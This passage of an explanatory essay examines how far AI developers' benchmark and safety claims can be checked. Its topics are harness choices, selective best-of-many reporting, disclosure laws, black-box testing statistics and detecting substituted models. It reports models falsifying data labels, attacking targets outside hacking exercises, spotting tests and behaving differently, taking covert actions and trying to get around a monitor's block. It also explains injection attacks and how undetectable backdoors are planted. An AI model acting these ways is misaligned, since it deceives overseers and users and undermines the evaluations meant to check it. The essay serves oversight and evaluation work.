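Astra saturates the benchmark in one harness and is well short of the top in the other. OpenAI disclosed which harness it had used in the first footnote to its announcement, where it also mentioned a change to two settings "to better match real-world performance". The footnote doesn't give Astra's score without the change.

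The comparison with the previous model is more misleading. OpenAI's results table puts Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage repeated the mismatched pair without a caveat.

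OpenAI knew before the launch how much the two settings mattered. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks earlier, describes the same experiment with Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest moves too. Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the history instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens.

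Sol's 38.3% and Astra's 99.9% aren't directly comparable either, even though both models used the two settings. Sol's figure comes from the public games, and Astra's comes from a set that ARC Prize does not make public. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the non-public set.

The percentages are easy to misread in another way. A score of 62.7% doesn't mean that Astra finished 62.7% of the games. The score compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline, and OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A reader who assumes that people score 100% will underrate Astra's performance in the Standard harness. (The assumption is natural, since ARC Prize also states that humans can solve all of the games.)

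According to Forlini, the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's score as 98.6%, and the published version gave a higher one. In ARC Prize's table, 98.6% is the result at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% is the result at high effort. OpenAI's small print describes its scores as "the maximum at any effort", so the most likely reason for the change is that the company switched from reporting one run to reporting the best of six. The difference is small here, and the scores don't rise steadily with effort, so some of it is probably luck.

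A buyer who uses OpenAI's own tools should care more about the 99.9% score, and someone who wants to know how far models have improved since July should care more about the 62.7%. ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and it thinks a future AI with general human-level ability should manage its own notes. OpenAI argues that it trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning and deploys them that way in its products, so a test that deletes the reasoning measures something no customer would use. Both positions are reasonable. Any developer can turn on the settings, and The Next Web reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

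ARC Prize considers Astra a noticeable step up in capability but writes that it is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). It notes that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world.

For ARC-AGI-3, a reader needed to know the harness, the effort setting, the set of games, what the percentage meant and the conditions of the comparison score. OpenAI's announcement supplied some of these details, and ARC Prize supplied most of the rest. No outside organization provides such details for Astra's hallucination rate, because only OpenAI holds the test.

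### Publishing the best of many results

Picking the best of six runs is a mild form of selective reporting, in which a company runs many tests and publishes the flattering ones. Even if every published figure is accurate, readers can still get a false impression because they don't know how many results the company left out.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found selective reporting on a large scale at Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site then estimates a strength β for each model such that the chance of model *i* beating model *j* is

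P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((β_j − β_i)/400))

on the usual scale for such ratings. A lead of 17 points therefore means winning about 52% of the time.

Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in 2025, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

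Private entries would help a company even if they were all the same model. Each measured score is the model's true strength plus random error, and the highest of several scores tends to have a lucky error. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of two copies will on average score 0.56σ above the true strength, the best of 10 will score 1.5σ above it, and the best of 27 about 2σ.

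Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site by entering two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. At that level of error, a company that entered 27 identical copies could expect its best score to be about 20 points too high. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

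Part of the second gap is real. Developers usually finish training with several candidate versions and have to choose one, and if the Arena helps them find the better candidate, their customers benefit. The problem is using the same votes to choose the winner and to advertise it. A company could avoid this by discarding the first score and collecting new votes for the version it chose. Singh and colleagues proposed stricter rules, under which the site would publish every score permanently and limit each company to a stated number of private entries, perhaps three at a time.

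Each private entry also gave the company more of the questions that Arena visitors ask, which it could use for training. Singh and colleagues trained models with different shares of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions that resembles the site's. Raising the share from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other kinds of task.

Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard and had complained to the organisers about how its models fared. Their recommendations therefore deserve careful reading, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their motives. The top-ranked version of a model may also differ from the one on sale. Forlini recalls that Meta denied reports that it had boosted Llama 4's results by testing an internal version, and that Yann LeCun, formerly its chief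 AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

Companies can also leave out questions. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it claimed a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 74.5%. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*, OpenAI later added a one-line note that it had used only 477 of the problems. GPT-5's score on the full set would be about 71.5% if it failed all 23 missing problems and about 76.1% if it solved them all. Readers needed the note to discover that the published score didn't establish which of the two models was ahead.

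### Overlap and faulty tests

Even if a developer runs every test and publishes every score, the results can mislead if the model was trained on the test questions. Training data includes much of the public internet, where benchmark questions and their answers often end up. A model trained on a question may reproduce the answer, which would make its score overstate how well it would do on new questions of the same kind. Outsiders can rarely check for overlap because they can't search the training data.

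Developers can reduce the risk that a model learned the test material in training by using material newer than its training data. OpenAI did this when testing Astra's hacking abilities. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have learned about the older flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version from flaws in Google's Chrome browser that dated from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39% on that version.

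The whole 61-point gap can't safely be attributed to memory. According to OpenAI's footnotes, the new test contains just 20 flaws, all severe and all in Chrome, and some may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, so the highest achievable score is unknown. Each flaw is worth five points, so small changes in the rules visibly affect the score. Sol scored 5.5% under the benchmark's limit of 300 turns and 11.5% with fewer limits, a difference of about one flaw. OpenAI's announcement has shown both figures at different times.

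Faults in a benchmark can also make correct answers count as failures. SWE-bench Verified grades a model's fixes to programs by running automated tests, and a badly written test can reject a fix that works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models had often failed. As The Decoder reported, at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

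At least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are therefore faulty. A model that repaired every program correctly might score only about 84%, while one that remembered the expected answers could score higher. The gap of 0.4 percentage points between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which had seemed worth arguing about, amounts to two problems and now looks less meaningful. System cards can't disclose such faults before anybody finds them, and these were found well after companies had begun to advertise their scores.

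### Four ways to control information about risk

Incomplete footnotes may result from haste, but companies in other industries have deliberately managed information about the risks of their products. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, by Ezell and Bucknall, uses the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to sort the practices AI developers might adopt into four types.

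- Information generation: influencing which research takes place, and how.
- Information visibility: controlling which findings reach people inside and outside the company. Publishing one score out of 27 would belong here.
- Perceived credibility: shaping how far people trust the evidence and how they interpret it.
- Information acknowledgment: avoiding or limiting any recognition that a risk exists.

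The list describes practices that firms have an incentive to adopt, but it doesn't establish that AI developers adopt all of them. It is useful mainly because it shows that a better system card would address only some of these practices. A rule requiring companies to publish all their test results would make those results visible, but it would strengthen the temptation, which Anderljung and colleagues described, to avoid running a test.

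Ezell and Bucknall therefore consider seven kinds of policy. Three would take control of the evidence away from the company, by improving scientific oversight, having outsiders assess the risks, or requiring experiments. Another three would make concealment harder or more expensive, by changing liability rules, limiting confidentiality, and protecting people who report risks. The seventh is expanding legal privileges. A company may investigate a danger more willingly if claimants can't use the results against it in court, but the public may not see the results either.

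### What the law compels

For years, developers could decide whether and when to publish a system card. In 2023, leading companies promised the White House that they would publish reports for all significant new models. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Google could argue that it hadn't broken its promise, because the promise didn't specify a date. NTIA had warned that disclosure at a company's discretion is less useful for holding it to account than standard, regular disclosure.

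California was the first US state to require some of these disclosures. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws. The act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

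Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights and governs its own use of its models. It must also post a report on its website before it makes a new frontier model available to others, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. The report summarises the model's capabilities and intended uses, the results of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators, according to another firm, Latham & Watkins. A company that released a model before publishing a report on it, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now be breaking the law if the model was large enough to qualify.

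Other information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries concern unreleased models, which the public knows least about. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the office, normally within 15 days. Developers may black out parts of the published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

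New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish how they manage serious risks and to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers.

The European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. For models that were already on the market by then, developers have until August 2027. Developers must also prepare technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, but they need to show it only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request. Businesses that build on the model receive a shorter version. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

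A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how a developer can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies. Companies that sign the safety chapter give the AI Office a full report on each of their most capable models, but publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce risks.

| Law | What everyone can read | What only authorities receive | Who can check |
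|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; a report with each new frontier model | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | The Attorney General can seek civil penalties |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety framework | Incident reports | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General can sue |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Summary of training content; sometimes a summary of the safety report | Technical documentation on request; incident reports; full safety reports from companies that signed | The AI Office can demand documents and test models itself |

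A reader in California therefore gets more test results than one in Europe, but European regulators have more power to check their accuracy. The AI Office can request access to a model, including its source code, and since August 2026 the AI Act has provided for fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also requires officials to keep information confidential, so the public may never learn what they find.

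None of these laws would have given readers everything they needed to check the claims about Astra. *California SB 53* (2025) covers "catastrophic risk", which it limits to dangers such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A rate of invented facts and a score on a set of puzzle games both fall outside that definition. Even for risks that meet it, the law requires a summary of the results but doesn't require a company to release its test questions or its harness. Ordinary rules against misleading advertising still apply, but somebody would first have to show that a figure was misleading.

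SB 53 is also hard to enforce because false reports are hard to detect. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General enforces it with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). But it doesn't require independent audits of the reports, or require the Office of Emergency Services to rerun the tests behind them. If a developer published a false result from a test that only it could run, the state would probably learn of it only from an employee. The law protects employees who report such problems and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so.

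## What testing through a public interface can establish

An outsider who doubts a developer's published figure can test the model, since anyone with an account has black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box testing, because outputs are concrete evidence about the system itself and testers can try situations that have not come up yet. Its claim that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice" is true only if the model treats testers as it treats everyone else, and there is now a good deal of evidence that some models don't.

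### From answers to a rate

In a black-box test, the tester chooses inputs, checks each output against a rule, and uses the results to estimate how often the model would do the same thing again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models. Apollo ran Astra 10,000 times on a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of those runs (0.17%). Allowing for chance, the true rate on that task is probably between 0.10% and 0.27%.

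GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. With only 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 27% to 46%, but that range is narrow enough to show that the two models differ.

Testers have to repeat the runs because a model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce an honest label once and a false one the next time. Marking the answers is often the weakest step. It is easy when the rule is to look for an exact match, and much harder when somebody has to judge whether an answer would help a criminal. If the markers catch only half the failures, the measured failure rate will be half the true rate.

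### "It can" and "it never does"

One genuine success is enough to prove that a model can do something. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside the exercise, for example by offering malicious code to an open-source project. A single such run would have shown that Astra sometimes tries this, though not that the attack works, because other AI models were simulating the internet. The tester also has to rule out cheating, which made METR's results for Sol hard to interpret.

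When the claim is that a model never does something, clean runs can only put a ceiling on how often it does. Suppose that a model fails on a share *p* of requests. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

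After 10,000 trials without a failure, the ceiling on the failure rate is 0.03%. Popular models handle many requests, and over a billion uses that ceiling allows up to 300,000 failures. To lower it to under 100 failures per billion uses, a tester would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

The upper limit also applies to the average failure rate. A rate of 0.03% could mean that everyone faces the same small risk, or that the model fails every time for the three users in 10,000 who phrase a question in a particular way.

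### What the rule assumes

The trials have to be independent. Suppose a tester writes 100 prompts and runs each one 100 times. If a prompt that causes a failure does so nearly every time, the repeats add almost no information. The tester has in effect run about 100 trials, so the ceiling on the failure rate is 3%, a hundred times higher than it would be for 10,000 independent trials.

The most important assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Apollo ran the labelling task another 20,000 times with prompts that explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, and Astra falsified nothing. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the falsification rate with those prompts is 0.015% at 95% confidence. The measured rate with the original prompt was about eleven times that limit. Both results are correct, but each applies only to its own prompt. Similarly, after the AI Security Institute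 reworded its exercise to rule out internet access more explicitly, the 60 runs with outside attacks fell to 2 in 500.

Real use also includes people trying to make the model fail. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to test them, hid malicious instructions in material an AI agent would read while working. With 15 attempts per scenario, its estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. An attacker can keep trying, so the success rate for a single attempt understates the danger. If every attempt were independent and every scenario equally hard, 8.5% over 15 attempts would be only about 0.6% per attempt.

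Casper and colleagues point out that there are so many possible inputs that testers must guess which ones matter. They add that a black-box tester can't examine the model separately from the filters around it. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model may have declined or a filter may have blocked it. If a filter blocked it, the refusal isn't evidence of how another product that uses the same model without that filter would respond.

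OpenAI makes some tests more realistic by replaying real work. It took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra write a new ending. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them (0.063%), compared with 73 for Sol. The replays were still somewhat distinguishable from real work. When another model had to pick the genuine ending from a pair, it chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Outsiders can't repeat the test because OpenAI holds the conversations.

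### The Volkswagen case

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official laboratory tests from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software ran the emissions controls in full during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, found the discrepancy by attaching portable instruments to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. More laboratory tests would not have revealed it. The researchers reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times.

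The road tests showed that something was wrong, but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted to the software in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

An AI model can learn to tell a test from real use without its developer intending it, because its training data includes a lot of writing about AI tests and its training consists largely of graded tasks. Volkswagen's engineers, by contrast, deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests.

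### Models that recognise tests

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness. Its effect on the rule of three is easy to work out if a model recognises a share *r* of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other *n*(1 − *r*) trials say anything about its behaviour in real use, so the ceiling becomes

3 / (*n*(1 − *r*))

If 10,000 trials produce no failures but the model recognises 90% of them as tests (*r* = 0.9), the ceiling on its failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.3%, or three million failures in a billion uses. If the model recognises half the tests, the ceiling only doubles. At 99% it is a hundred times higher, and if the model recognises every test there is no ceiling. The formula may understate the ceiling, because the tests a model fails to recognise may be the ones that offer the least opportunity to misbehave.

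Researchers usually measure *r* by reading the model's chain of thought and counting the runs in which it mentions being tested. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study with OpenAI, compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental OpenAI training run. This training was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, yet the share of samples that mentioned being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collects some other figures, and OpenAI's system card for Astra reports recent ones.

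| Model | Test | Share of runs that mention being tested | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Apollo's tests for scheming | Up to a third | Li and colleagues |
| Experimental OpenAI model | Apollo's and OpenAI's tests, early and late in training | 2.0%, then 20.6% | Apollo Research |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's tests, over the course of training | 20%, rising to 80% | Li and colleagues |
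| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, extra-high reasoning effort | 27.7% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, extra-high reasoning effort | 41.1% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replayed coding tasks | 2.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed coding tasks | 9.6% | OpenAI |

Only some of the rows are comparable, because they come from different tests. Astra mentions testing more often than GPT-5.5 or Sol did under the same conditions. It does so much less often in replays of real work than in Apollo's invented scenarios, which is a point in favour of replays. The rate in the original coding conversations was 0.76%. Because Apollo had only three days with Astra and the model showed high awareness of being tested, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's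 alignment, meaning how well the model's aims match what its developer intended.

All of these figures are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reported that evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 was "significant, and not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts the company found signs in the model's internal activity that it was considering whether it was being tested. According to the system card quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that model mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor did, but other analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use anyway. Zvi expects later models to get better at spotting tests while mentioning it less. If he is right, counting those mentions will understate evaluation awareness by a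 growing margin.

Li and colleagues tested whether models can tell tests from real use by asking them directly. They gathered 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each one, such as whether the interaction came from a benchmark. Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models.

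They treat this as an upper bound, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The bound assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. Differences of a few hundredths between models' scores may also mean little. In one experiment, every model rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, so a model's score depends partly on which model wrote the conversations used as examples of real use.

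#### Does recognition change behaviour?

In at least one study, a model's thoughts about being tested affected its behavior. Apollo and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. The rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3, while mentions of being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. The researchers then edited o3's reasoning to see whether the two changes were connected. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions became more common when they removed thoughts about testing and less common when they inserted some.

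It's unclear from the edits how much of the improvement came from o3's awareness that it was being tested, because it may have recognised many tests without saying so. The same kind of training cut deception only from 31.4% to 14.2% on conversations modelled on real ChatGPT use. OpenAI gives awareness of testing as one possible reason for the smaller effect, but warns that the two measurements used different methods.

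A model may also behave worse when it suspects a test. In the AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it knew they were fake, the 60 bad runs would overstate the danger. The Institute had not determined whether this was the case when OpenAI published the card. The Institute noted that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly decided that parts of a real system were simulated before acting out of bounds, so a model's belief that its surroundings are simulated isn't much of a safeguard.

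One partial remedy is to discard the runs in which a model mentions testing. When OpenAI did this with its replayed coding tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Discarding these runs makes the comparison more credible, but it doesn't remove runs where either model noticed the test without mentioning it. Outsiders using a public interface can't filter runs this way because developers generally don't show customers the raw chain of thought.

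Evaluators disagree about how serious the problems with testing are. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that test results are hard to apply to other settings. But he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

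### Hidden behaviour that no practical test will find

Evaluation awareness is a matter of degree, and better tests can reduce it. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that better black-box tests won't uncover. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger.

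In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has added a mechanism that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by altering a few insignificant digits in the application, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The company could sell this service to applicants.

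The backdoor relies on digital signatures, which also let a phone check that a software update comes from its maker. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but others can check the signature. The backdoored model checks whether certain digits of the application form a valid signature for the rest. If they do, it gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise, it gives the normal answer.

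A tester without the key would have to guess a valid signature. If only one string of 128 binary digits were valid for a given application, a random guess would succeed about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. Goldwasser and colleagues show that even a tester who can query both the clean model and the backdoored one can't feasibly find an input on which they differ. The rule of three still gives a correct upper bound on the failure rate for ordinary applications, which is close to zero, but that bound doesn't limit how often someone with the key can trigger the backdoor.

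The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures in a reasonable amount of computing time. Mathematicians have not proved this, but much of the internet's security depends on it too. A second result covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It requires further assumptions about hard mathematical problems and applies only to particular training methods, which are much simpler than those used for frontier models. Both results concern classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. They show what a dishonest trainer could do, not that any AI company has done it.

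Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found a limit on attackers who can only tamper with training data. If a model learns a trigger rule from wrongly labelled examples that an attacker slipped into the data, a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples of triggers as the attacker used can learn the rule in the same way. An attack that relies on a rule too hard for the defender to learn fails, because the model can't learn it either. Experiments on four modest-sized language models agreed with the proof.

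This helps a developer worried about poisoned data more than it helps the public. Kaneko deals with reconstructing the rule behind a known backdoor, which is a different problem from detecting one. The defender also needs the weights and examples of the trigger, and someone with an ordinary account has neither. The limit also doesn't apply to a dishonest developer, who can write a backdoor directly into the weights.

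### Bans, bills and silent updates

Safety testers have to send the kinds of requests that usage policies forbid, such as asking for help with a cyberattack. A developer that sees only the requests may close the tester's account, and the tester may worry about being sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks developers to make two voluntary commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to take legal action against good-faith research in the public interest if the researchers follow established practice for disclosing security flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to close researchers' accounts for doing such research.

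*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* objects that Meta and Anthropic had kept sole discretion over what counts as good faith, which would let a company withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings it disliked. A company's promise also can't protect researchers from prosecutors or from lawsuits brought by others.

Speakers at an October 2024 workshop of academics, companies and officials repeated the call for safe harbours, according to the technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, pointed out that software security has settled rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when, while his own procedure for AI flaws amounted to writing a paper and posting it online. It is unclear whom to tell when a flaw in a developer's interface also affects every business that has built on it.

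Testing costs money too. At a hypothetical price of $2 per run of a long task, ten thousand runs cost $20,000 before grading. The ceiling on the failure rate falls only in proportion to the number of runs, so lowering it from 0.03% to 0.0001%, or one in a million, would take three million clean runs and cost $6 million. Outsiders can afford enough runs to discover that a model often does something bad, but usually not enough to show that it does so very rarely.

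The result applies only to the version tested. Developers update models without always announcing it, and a change to the filters or to the standing instructions can alter behaviour even when the weights stay the same. If a model changes halfway through 10,000 trials, only 5,000 of them concern the current version, and the ceiling for that version doubles. Testers can use dated versions where a developer offers them, and can rerun a small fixed set of prompts every week to catch a shift. (Statistical tests can sometimes tell whether a different model is answering.)

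### Harder tests to recognise

The researchers who uncovered Volkswagen's emissions cheating tested its cars on public roads. Outside testers can similarly use ordinary accounts that don't identify them. This would guard against a developer that gives known evaluators a better model or a stricter filter. Meta did something similar in 2025, when it entered a version of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena that differed from the one it released. An outsider who uses only a registered research account can't rule out that the public gets a different model or filter.

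An anonymous account does not prevent the model itself from recognising a test, because the models that Li and colleagues studied could do so from the text of the conversation alone. Using such an account may also break the developer's rules, so a safe harbour would have to allow it explicitly.

Casper and colleagues warn that a developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. A new test that the tester keeps private prevents this, at least the first time it is used. OpenAI built several of its tests for Astra after training had finished. One tested whether a model would try to get around a block after a monitor had just stopped an action. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried in 5% of runs and Astra in none. Astra can't have trained on that test, though it may have trained on similar situations.

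Running a private test through a public interface makes it less useful for later testing, because every question passes through the developer's computers, where it could be kept. A tester can hold back some questions for the next version, write new ones regularly, or get the developer to agree not to keep the ones it receives.

The public may be the most promising source of realistic questions. Li and colleagues drew on coding sessions and chats that users had published, and an outside group could replay donated conversations much as OpenAI replays its own. Li and colleagues found that regenerating up to nine messages at the end of a conversation still left traces of the model that wrote the rest, so a replay works best when the donated conversation was with a model from the same family as the one being tested. People with the most to hide are also unlikely to donate their conversations.

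## Proving which model produced an answer

An audit of one model is useless to a customer whose questions go to a different one, and the name on the invoice doesn't prove which model answered. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without changing the model's name. It could send requests to a smaller model when traffic is heavy, skip some of the model's layers, cut the time allowed for reasoning, or reuse its answer to a similar earlier request. It could also quantise the model, which means storing each weight in fewer bits (4 or 8, say, instead of 16). A quantised model needs less memory, often runs faster and usually answers almost as well.

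Some substitutions are innocent. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider may reroute requests to a less busy variant to balance the load. Whatever the reason, the customer gets something other than what the auditor tested.

### Comparing samples of answers

A single answer is rarely enough to identify the model that produced it, but a few hundred can be. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a statistical method called a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

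Their measure starts by counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt contain the same token. The distance between the piles is

D = (average count within the reference pile) + (average count within the service's pile) − 2 × (average count across the piles)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service match at 14, and a reference answer and a service answer match at 9. Then D = 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. If the same model wrote everything, the three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero. To find out whether 8 is unusually large, the tester randomly splits all the answers into two new groups, recalculates D, and repeats this many times. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give a D of 8 or more, chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the reference answers and the service's.

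The significance level of such a test is how often it wrongly flags an honest provider, and its power is how often it detects a real difference. At a 5% significance level, with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and otherwise altered models.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that nine companies were running in the summer of 2024. Each service offered one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes. Eleven of the 31 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's weights, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's services failed every test. Its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was, though this doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model. Its answers were less varied than the original's, and a different sampling setting could also cause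 that. (All of Together AI's services passed. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, as the paper discloses.)

### Substituting only some of the answers

A dishonest provider can substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a quantised Llama model with answers from the original. When the quantised share fell to 20%, the two-sample test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest service. This is because if a share ρ of the answers comes from the substitute, D shrinks to ρ² times its full value, which is a twenty-fifth at 20%.

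Other simple checks failed too. When Cai and colleagues asked models to identify themselves, the models gave only a family name, and a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often changed even that answer. Classifiers trained to distinguish a quantised model's text from the original's were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Quantisation barely changed benchmark scores. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test, and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. A provider could also recognise the benchmark's questions and send only those to the real model.

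*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that examines answers one at a time, so that a few odd ones don't disappear into an average. The tester runs a copy of the claimed model and calculates how improbable each token of the service's answer is under it. Each answer gets a score

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

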